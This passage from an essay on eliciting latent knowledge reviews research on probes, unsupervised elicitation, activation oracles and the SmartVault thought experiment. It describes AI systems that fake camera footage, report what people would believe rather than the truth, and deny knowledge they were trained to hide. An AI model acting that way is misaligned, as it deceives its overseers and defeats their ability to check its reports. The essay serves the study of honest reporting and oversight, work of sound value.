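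Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. They measured success by the AUROC, which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the hardest test, the probes learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to judge the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method averaged 0.79. A probe that learned Bob's answers averaged 0.53, and one that learned the truth on Alice's prompts averaged 0.87. The share of the gap that the method recovered is therefore:

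(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

Mallen and colleagues report 75 per cent from unrounded figures, and 89 per cent when the questions were no harder than those used to train the probe. The best method needed labels. CCS, which doesn't need them, recovered 54 per cent in the hardest test, and only 15 per cent when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's. These results suggest that avoiding labels wasn't an advantage on hard questions, though it should have been.

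They also tried to detect wrong answers without working out the right ones. A detector learned what the activations normally looked like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95 on average. The name "Bob", which appeared in every case the detector was supposed to flag, may explain part of this result. It can't explain all of it, because the detector did noticeably worse on three sets of questions where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes.

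The quirky models reproduce part of ELK's problem, in which two reporters fit the training labels equally well. On Alice's prompts, "what is true" and "what the model is about to say" have the same answer, so the labels don't determine which one a probe learns. On Bob's prompts the answers differ, and most probes in the middle layers followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. But the experiment has no equivalent of a human simulator, whose answers may match neither the truth nor the model's usual output. Bob's rule doesn't fill that role because it gives wrong answers even on easy questions, so Alice's labels rule out a probe that simply applies it.

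The models also had an easier job than the SmartVault's predictor, because their training included correct answers to Alice's hard questions, while nobody can give the predictor correct answers about hidden tampering. Mallen and colleagues describe a benchmark by Roger, Greenblatt and others (2023) that omits such answers from the models' training. It trains models on several measurements that stand in for an outcome, then trains probes only on cases where the measurements are accurate. Mallen and colleagues think the omission makes the benchmark a worse analogy for supervising a capable model, but it is closer to a predictor that learns only from a camera.

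Weak-to-strong training, which a second group led by Burns studied in 2023, fine-tunes a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. The student can become more accurate than its supervisor while still copying some of the supervisor's errors. How much it copies should depend on how easily it can learn the pattern in those errors. Mallen and colleagues saw something similar when their models struggled to learn Bob's mistakes about authors and capital cities. A student that is right where its supervisor is wrong can't be a perfect simulator of that supervisor, even though the wrong labels favour a simulator. This doesn't show what happens when every training label is right.

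These experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are weak by current standards. More recent work tries to get more accurate and more detailed answers.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that are consistent and that a language model can predict from one another. Correct marks on a maths test are predictable in this way, because someone who saw most of them could work out that they recorded correctness and predict the rest. The language model is pretrained, which means it has learned from a large amount of text but has not been further trained to behave as an assistant. ICM compares one model's labels for different questions, whereas peer prediction compares the answers of separate models.

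The score for a set of labels is:

U = α × [ln P(y₁ | the other labels) + … + ln P(yₙ | the other labels)] − number of contradictions

P(y₁ | the other labels) is the probability that the model gives the first label after seeing the first question and all the other questions with their labels. α sets the weight of this part, and Wen and colleagues usually started with 50. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could give every statement the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. The penalty applies to simple contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct.

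Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It chooses the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

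| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with ICM | Accuracy with CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The reference labels in the first two rows are the benchmarks' answers. In the third row, each reference label comes from a single human annotator, while the test answers come from a majority of four, so ICM beat ordinary human labels on this task. The results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected they had accidentally trained on the correct labels. They repeated the work with a copy of the data without labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code.

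They also designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. In each pair of poems, they counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, but they told the model only to judge quality. ICM did no better than guessing, because it can find only concepts that are already prominent, or "salient", in the model.

Wen and colleagues accept Farquhar and colleagues' criticism of CCS, and say that mutual predictability overcomes it. For the SmartVault, that would require the true labels to be easier to predict from one another than the labels people would give. Suppose that the model can predict each label with probability 0.95 if the labels record where the diamond is, and 0.99 if they record whether a person would think it safe. Over 100 nights, the sums of logarithms are:

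Where the diamond is: 100 × ln 0.95 ≈ −5.1

What a person would think: 100 × ln 0.99 ≈ −1.0

Neither set contains a contradiction, so ICM would choose between them only by how easily the model can predict each one. Here it would select what a person would think, but it would select the truth if the two probabilities were reversed.

A theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), explains why coherence can still improve accuracy. It treats a set of answers as coherent if the set has a short description under the pretrained model. Because that model has already learned from the largest available sample of data, the paper regards the whole process as partly supervised. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that coherent answers can be false, since most false stories would fit poorly with the model's training data. It helps less against the human simulator, because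 much of that data records what people believe, and a false story that people would find convincing may fit it well.

ICM can recover opinions as well as facts. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies it to survey questions, where a label is correct if it matches what people prefer. Models shown ICM's labels accepted exactly one of two opposite options more often than models shown the real survey answers, and they were still accurate about people's preferences. The work was meant to recover opinions, and its prompts asked for them, but the results show that coherence can pick out a set of human attitudes when those are what the model treats as relevant.

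Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of responses labelled by ICM, then used it to score the assistant's responses during further training. The assistant did as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Another reward model scored the assistants for this comparison, so the results can show that ICM replaces human labels at low cost, but not whether it detects something that graders would miss.

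### When something else is more prominent than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of these methods have been too easy. The usual datasets have no feature more prominent than truth, contain about as many true statements as false ones, and include only questions that the model can answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and used them to test CCS, probes trained on easy labelled questions, and a method similar to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly uses a model's own answers as examples. No method did reliably well on any of the three problems.

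They list human beliefs first among the features that might be more prominent than truth. To test something similar, they took pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In other versions, they added punctuation to one solution or changed its tense. The character's agreement was the most prominent of the three features and did the most damage.

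Another test used real statements by politicians, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning. The prompt specified which of the two the method should find. Most methods found political leaning whichever the prompt specified, so they did well when the target was leaning and badly when it was accuracy. The results were similar for online comments, where toxicity was more prominent than the other properties.

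The character agreed with solutions at random, so a probe that followed the character would score about 50 per cent, which would expose it. A human simulator is harder to expose because human belief is closely related to the truth. Canavan and colleagues also trained on easy questions that compared the sizes of numbers and included no character to agree with, whereas the easy cases in ELK contain many human judgements, all of them correct.

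The second problem, unbalanced data, is serious for a security system because theft is rare. Canavan and colleagues trained probes to recognise malicious computer commands when 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe. The rescaling step causes part of the difficulty. Suppose an activation is +1 for a correct "safe" label and −1 for an incorrect one. If half the examples are safe, the average is 0, and subtracting it keeps the two groups at +1 and −1. If every example is safe, the average is +1, and subtracting it leaves 0 everywhere, so the probe has nothing to learn from.

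For the third problem, they mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, such as a government policy. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Similarly, a designer would want a reporter not to answer confidently when a question has no clear meaning in the predictor's terms.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they trained several probes without labels, hoping that at least one would find the truth. Second, they used labelled easy questions to exclude irrelevant features from those that a label-free method finds. Both remedies helped sometimes, but not reliably. The second would not exclude the human simulator, which also gets the easy questions right.

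### Models that answer questions about activations

A probe is trained to answer one question, while ELK's reporter should answer any plain question about the world. Several groups now train language models to do something close to this. In LatentQA, one model receives another model's activations and a question in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, extended this approach from narrow tasks, such as identifying a model's hidden instructions, to arbitrary questions. They trained their "oracles" on a larger and more varied set of questions, with activations from different layers. They also tested the oracles on activations from models that had learned new information through fine-tuning, a kind the oracles had never seen in training.

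An activation oracle is very similar in form to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues described in 2021, but it is hard to know where the oracle's answers come from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that current oracles can be vague, invent things, and give answers that nobody can verify as faithful to the activations. It also describes text inversion, in which an oracle may use the activations to reconstruct the text that the model being studied was reading, and then answer from that text as any reader could.

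If the text contained the answers to all its test questions, an oracle could get a perfect score by text inversion, which means reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that. The human simulator similarly answers from the predicted footage. Standard training encourages text inversion because one of the tasks is to predict the words that come before or after a given set of activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions in the text at once, and a stronger signal from the activations. These changes may make the answers more specific, but they don't remove the advantage of reconstructing the text when it is enough to answer the question.

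To rule out text inversion, researchers can ask about something that the model knows but the text doesn't contain. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model always replied as if the user were a woman but, when asked directly, said it didn't know the user's gender. Another language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret using several techniques, some of which used the trained model's activations. The most successful techniques didn't need activations. They supplied the beginning of a response for the model to continue, and the continuation often revealed the secret.

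If the conversation doesn't reveal the secret, an auditor who reports only what a reader would believe should fail this test. The test therefore distinguishes reading the model's knowledge from reading the text, which many earlier tests don't do. But the secret is a simple fact that people planted and can describe in a few words, so there is no ontology mismatch. The model has also learned to withhold an answer of its own, and a human simulator has no such answer.

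*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate personality within the original model instead of using an outside model. This personality can use the model's internal states directly, which may give it better access to what the model knows. But the training still has to reward honest answers, and if it does so only where people can check them, a personality that reports what people believe would earn the same reward as an honest one.

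*MechELK* (2026) locates activations that seem to carry knowledge, changes them to check that they affect the output, and then strengthens them so that the model states what it knows. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Researchers need the correct answer to count the model's answer as wrong, so this figure can't show how often the method would succeed where people are mistaken. Like a removal test, the check for an effect on the output wouldn't distinguish between ELK's two reporters.

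### Questions that labellers get wrong

A benchmark of common misconceptions doesn't provide the missing test, even though people often get its questions wrong. ICM's 91 per cent accuracy on one such benchmark shows that it wasn't imitating a typical misinformed person. But the benchmark's answers come from what experts know, so a simulator of well-informed people would also do well. It could learn from the many people who correct misconceptions on the internet.

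Wen and colleagues came closer with a task that people do poorly. A model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to say which the man wrote. Five annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time on 100 test pairs, while ICM reached about 80 per cent, almost the same as training on the correct answers. If the 100 pairs were typical, ICM can't have been copying these annotators, because even if it was right on every pair they got right, it must also have been right on at least half of the roughly 40 per cent they got wrong.

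Giving the model the annotators' labels as examples produced worse results than ICM, which ignores those labels. Research that Canavan and colleagues cite similarly found that fine-tuning on mistaken human answers can make a model less accurate.

The blog task still differs from the SmartVault because its annotators were right on only 54 per cent of the training pairs, barely better than chance, so many of their mistakes may have been guesses. A model could not learn to predict such guesses, but it could learn to predict the mistake that annotators would share if the SmartVault's footage were faked.

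A closer test would combine real human errors with the design of the quirky models. Researchers could train a reporter only on questions that people answer correctly, then test it on questions where nearly everyone makes the same mistake but the model has learned the correct answer. A perfect human simulator would get almost all of the test questions wrong, and a direct translator would get most of them right. The experiment with Alice and the companies has this structure, but it uses an invented person and a prejudice stated in the prompt. To run the closer test, researchers would need to know the true answers, so they could only use mistakes that somebody had already discovered.

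## Which parts of the eliciting-latent-knowledge problem are new?

Christiano and colleagues write that many researchers had described problems similar to ELK over the previous ten years. They see their main contribution as a more precise account of the problem, of possible approaches, and of why it looks hard. They also say that anyone who thinks ELK matters should give significant credit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers were interested in it long before they were.

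### The problem before 2021

The earliest written account they know of is de Blanc (2011), *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, from the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as a fact about moving atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, which may not refer to atoms at all, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc rejects defining the goal by what the agent's sensors register, even though the sensors stay the same when the model changes, because the agent's builders care about the world itself and the agent might manipulate the sensor signal.

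De Blanc instead looks for a translation, φ, that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it translates to:

U(new state) = sum over old states of φ(old state | new state) × U(old state)

He chooses φ by requiring that each model be able to simulate the other. Translating a state, predicting the effect of an action in the other model and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting the effect directly. The translated states should also predict the same sensor readings. In his test, an agent has a model of a corridor with four locations and the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It then gets a new model with five locations. The best of ten computer searches matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one and split the new middle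 location about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

Christiano and colleagues believe that de Blanc's method is open to the same kind of counterexample as their own proposals. Suppose that, in a tiny version of the SmartVault, the human model has two states, "safe" and "gone". The screen always shows a diamond in the "safe" state, and does so one time in a thousand in the "gone" state. The predictor's model has a third state, a theft behind a faked picture, in which the screen always shows a diamond. De Blanc measures the mismatch in sensor readings by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for this third state is ln(1/1), or 0, if it is translated as "safe", and ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9, if it is translated as "gone". If nothing further happens in the vault, the rest of his criterion doesn't favour "gone" either, so the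 method gives the human simulator's answer, "safe".

Christiano raised a related difficulty, the informed oversight problem, several years before ELK. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) explains that an overseer can fail to reward the right actions even if she is cleverer than the system she oversees, because the system may have had thoughts that she did not. For example, if she wants pictures of cats that contain no secret messages but can't detect such messages, she has to give every picture the same score. She could try to examine the system's thoughts too, but she would then need to understand how it thinks.

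*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes Christiano's suggestion that a system should produce a report along with each action, to help the overseer judge it. For example, a system that writes novels might list the books it borrowed from. The report should be informative even when it lowers the novel's score. This is close to the job of ELK's reporter, though the paper says it is not at all clear what form such reports should take in general.

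The same survey describes an example similar to the SmartVault. A designer wants an AI system to put food in a room, and trains it using a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when she sees food. The system finds a way to make an object that has the right weight and looks like a sandwich from where the camera and the person are. Taylor and colleagues point out that this strategy fits the training data as well as actually providing food does. They also doubt that more elaborate sensors would be enough for a very capable system.

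The fooled sensors, the tie between two strategies and the mismatch of concepts were all in print by 2016. Christiano and colleagues add that Yudkowsky's essay "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger" discusses essentially the same counterexample as the human simulator. Their report differs from the earlier work mainly in scope. They ask only plain questions, study models trained by gradient descent, and are less inclined to assume that such a model contains anything resembling a picture of the world.

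### Giving the vault's owner what the older methods need

Another way to look for something new is to give the SmartVault's owner whatever each older method requires, and then take it away again.

Suppose she can open the vault every morning, and no tampering can fool her inspection. A scoring rule then gives a human expert a reason to report honestly, and training on the inspection results breaks the tie in favour of the direct translator. If the translator gives a 0.02 probability that the diamond is there after a hidden theft, and the human simulator gives 0.95, their quadratic losses on that night are 0.0004 and 0.9025. With hidden thefts on one night in ten, the simulator's average loss is about 0.09 higher.

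Now suppose she can never open the vault, but several observers learn about the diamond in separate ways. A guard watches the back door, a scale sits under the pedestal, and a dealer hears when stolen diamonds come up for sale. If these observers have nothing else in common that they could report as easily, their reports will be correlated mainly because of the diamond, so peer prediction can reward honesty.

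A group of AI systems may not be a good substitute for such observers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes could make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's. Qiu and colleagues explain that a lie aimed at particular individuals stops being rewarded when the pool is large and diverse. But a human simulator's answers fit what nearly all people would believe after seeing the footage, so enlarging the pool wouldn't necessarily reduce the reward for those answers.

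Qiu and colleagues also argue that better-informed answers have an advantage, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This helps in the vault example only if the answer is detailed enough. If half of all thefts are hidden and the translator just answers "gone", an expert can only give even odds that a human simulator will say "safe". The expert could predict "safe" if the translator answered "gone, but the screen still shows it".

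Finally, suppose she has neither inspections nor independent observers, but has correct labels for nights like the ones when she will use the reporter. Someone might have staged the same kind of hidden theft and recorded what happened. A supervised probe could then learn to tell from the predictor's activations whether the diamond is still there, and she could test it on staged nights left out of its training. This condition overlaps with the first, since a reliable inspection also supplies labels, but staged thefts can help even if she never learns what happened on a real night.

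All three conditions fail if the tampering fools every inspector and observer and uses something nobody knows how to stage. The owner still has the footage and human answers from nights when people were right, but the human simulator fits both perfectly. To choose the direct translator, she has to use the predictor's internal calculations or knowledge of which functions training tends to produce.

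### A formal version of what remains

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They credit Christiano and colleagues with an informal account of the main difficulties, but say that the field lacked a precise framework for ELK. Their framework uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what and separate symbols mark an agent's decisions and the objective that training rewards. A variable is latent for someone who can't observe it directly. The developers' objective can't depend directly on variables that are latent for them.

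Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. It may also have to say whether the sun was shining, which no instrument records. They call an agent robustly capable if it does as well as possible on its training objective however circumstances change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always reads "no wind", and the agent knows this. If the objective compares its answers with observations from a different weather station, a robustly capable agent ignores the gauge and works out the wind from the other measurements. But if the objective compares its answers with the jammed gauge, a robustly capable agent keeps answering "no wind". Greater capability therefore makes the agent better at meeting its objective, even when the objective rewards wrong answers.

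Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee that the agent is honest, even if all the feedback during training is correct. A strategy that does not favour any robustly capable agent over another may produce one that simulates the evaluation process.

The theorem only rules out certainty, so it doesn't establish how often training would produce a simulator. It also leaves room for strategies that examine the agent's internal workings. The theorem makes exact an argument that was part of ELK from the start. Christiano and colleagues had suggested that the designer would need information beyond behaviour, since many reporters would do equally well in training.

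### Old ingredients

Economists have already studied informants who try to please the evaluator (yes men) and evaluators who lack the true answer (peer prediction), so neither problem is new. A less obvious difference from economics is the source of the informant's advantage. In peer prediction, each person has a private signal, and the models usually assume that everyone draws the right conclusions from their signal. In the SmartVault example, the labeller sees the actions and the whole video, so the predictor need not have any private signal. Its advantage is that it can work out what the actions will do.

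Friedl and colleagues illustrate both kinds of advantage. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but Johann Galle gained an observation that others lacked when he saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. A drone's operator, however, may receive exactly the same laser measurements as the drone's AI system and be unable to interpret them. This second kind of advantage makes it harder to fix ELK by sharing data. It also occurs between people, since a patient can look at her own X-ray and still need a radiologist, but she can usually find another radiologist.

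Machine-learning researchers use the term "underspecification" when several functions fit the same data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They retrained models for tasks such as recognising images and diagnosing disease, changing only details such as the random numbers used at the start of training. The models scored similarly on ordinary tests but behaved differently under new conditions, for example on corrupted images.

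The direct translator and the human simulator are a case of underspecification with two special features. D'Amour and colleagues could use stress tests to expose differences between models because they knew the right answers for the corrupted images, but the vault's owner doesn't know them for hidden thefts. More labels from the same people also wouldn't rule out the human simulator, because it reproduces the way they label.

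The owner could still look for disagreement between hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues discuss KWIK ("knows what it knows"), a method in which a learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, answers only if they all agree, and otherwise refers the question to a person. A learner that kept both the direct translator and the simulator would detect their disagreement about a hidden theft. But the labeller would look at the screen and answer "safe", and the learner would then discard the direct translator.

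She might do better to treat the disagreement as a warning and reject the plan. This would work only if the hypotheses included the direct translator and didn't disagree so often that she had to reject almost every plan. Taylor and colleagues report that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and a set of neural networks is not simple.

Philosophers know a version of the problem from Willard Van Orman Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist can make any of these translations fit everything speakers say by adjusting how she translates their other words. Quine concluded that no fact makes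 one of the translations the right one.

ELK raises a similar worry about the predictor. Translating one of its internal states as "the diamond is on the pedestal" may fit the labels no better than translating it as "a diamond or a perfect fake is on the pedestal". Christiano and colleagues warn that if familiar concepts are very complicated functions of a model's internal state, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure people hope to find there.

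However, these two translations give different answers about what is on the pedestal after a theft, and at most one is true. Quine's translations differ only in the referents they assign to the speaker's words. Christiano and colleagues consider only plain questions, so they can assume there is a right answer and ask how to get it. In this respect, ELK is easier than Quine's problem and closer to ordinary underspecification.

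Selecting a function instead of paying an agent and having access to the source's internal workings are both new to economics but routine in machine learning. Christiano and colleagues think that trying to understand a network's mechanisms and trying to train a reporter are extremely closely related. If a single artificial neuron tracked the diamond, either approach could find it fairly easily, although researchers would have to check that it wasn't a neuron for "a person thinks there is a diamond". If the right translation is more complicated than the predictor, both approaches need some way to decide between interpretations, and a full account of how to decide would itself be a plausible solution to ELK.

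The worst-case standard also has precedents. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees such as "the system makes zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, and considered any solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on a system not discovering some fact or strategy. Christiano and colleagues compare their method with the methodology of foreseeable difficulties, which Yudkowsky described in 2015. They are more willing than he was to consider strange counterexamples, and they don't claim that their method is necessary. They add the game between builder and breaker, which lets researchers reject proposals without first agreeing on what knowledge is.

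### Is ELK just label error and distribution shift?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that ELK doesn't need its own name because it combines two familiar problems, label error and distribution shift (where a model has to handle cases that differ from those it learned from). On this view, every hidden theft falls under one of the two. If the owner trains only on nights that people can judge, hidden thefts are a distribution shift. If she includes hidden thefts and asks people to label them, the labels are wrong.

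Some ELK researchers describe it in much the same way. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeats the quirky-model experiments on recurrent networks, states that the difficulty of ELK lies primarily in finding patterns that generalise to questions whose answers people can't verify. Friedl and colleagues treat the human simulator as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains capable in new circumstances but pursues an aim that matched the intended one only in training. Their theorem also weakens the label-error half of the sceptic's account, because it assumes perfect labels and so leaves only distribution shift.

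The best reply is that the usual remedy for each problem brings back the other. One remedy for distribution shift is to give more weight to training cases that will be more common later:

weight = share of such cases in later use / share of such cases in training

If open thefts make up 5 per cent of training nights and will make up 10 per cent of later nights, each one gets a weight of 2. But if hidden thefts will also make up 10 per cent of later nights and the training data contain none, their weight is 0.10/0, which is undefined. The owner has to add some hidden thefts to the training data. People then label those nights "safe". Their answers don't depend on where the diamond is, so correcting the labels requires another division by zero. If she removes the nights with doubtful labels, the training data again contain no hidden thefts.

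The two problems occur together because whatever hides the theft from the labeller also makes that night different from the nights she can label. Ordinary distribution shift can be addressed by labelling some new cases. When a medical model moves to a new hospital, for example, the doctors there can label some of their own scans. For ordinary label error, the designer can pay for more careful labels on a sample. Both remedies require people who can label the cases correctly, and hidden tampering prevents them from doing so.

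The SmartVault's search makes the problem worse because it selects plans by how good their footage looks. Suppose it considers a million plans, of which 100 would stop the robber and 900 would let him take the diamond but fake the footage. All 1,000 produce equally good footage, and the rest show an empty pedestal. Fewer than one plan in a thousand involves a fake, but if the system picks at random among the plans that look best, it has a 90 per cent chance of choosing one that does. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It concludes that the two leading ways to train systems for this work, generalisation and better oversight, both face new challenges.

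The sceptic replies that each of these problems is already known. Statisticians know that reweighting fails if the training data contain no cases of some kind, and that noisy labels are useless if they don't depend on the truth. Cases that change in response to the model are also familiar. Taylor and colleagues mention spammers who rewrite their messages to get past a filter, and imagine an army that disguises its tanks after learning of a classifier that detects them. On this view, ELK is a problem where the known limits of several existing methods apply at once.

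The people who run a spam filter find out about its mistakes when someone reads spam that got through. They can then label the message correctly and retrain the filter. The owner of the SmartVault gets no such feedback. This difference is real, but it comes from the owner's situation rather than a new kind of statistical error. People can agree on it and still disagree about whether the problem deserves a separate research programme.

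Their disagreement matters in practice because, if ELK is mainly distribution shift, a general improvement in how models generalise should solve much of it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a method of this kind. It trains a language model under many levels of oversight, tells the model which level applies, and then asks it in deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. In the vault, the model might learn how labels change as people go from glancing at the screen to studying it for hours, and extend the trend beyond what any person could do.

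However, the trend can continue in more than one direction. An ideal evaluator might know everything the predictor has worked out, or she might have unlimited patience but still think only in human concepts. Both evaluators would agree with every level of oversight in the training data, but only the first would notice a theft that relied on something outside human concepts.
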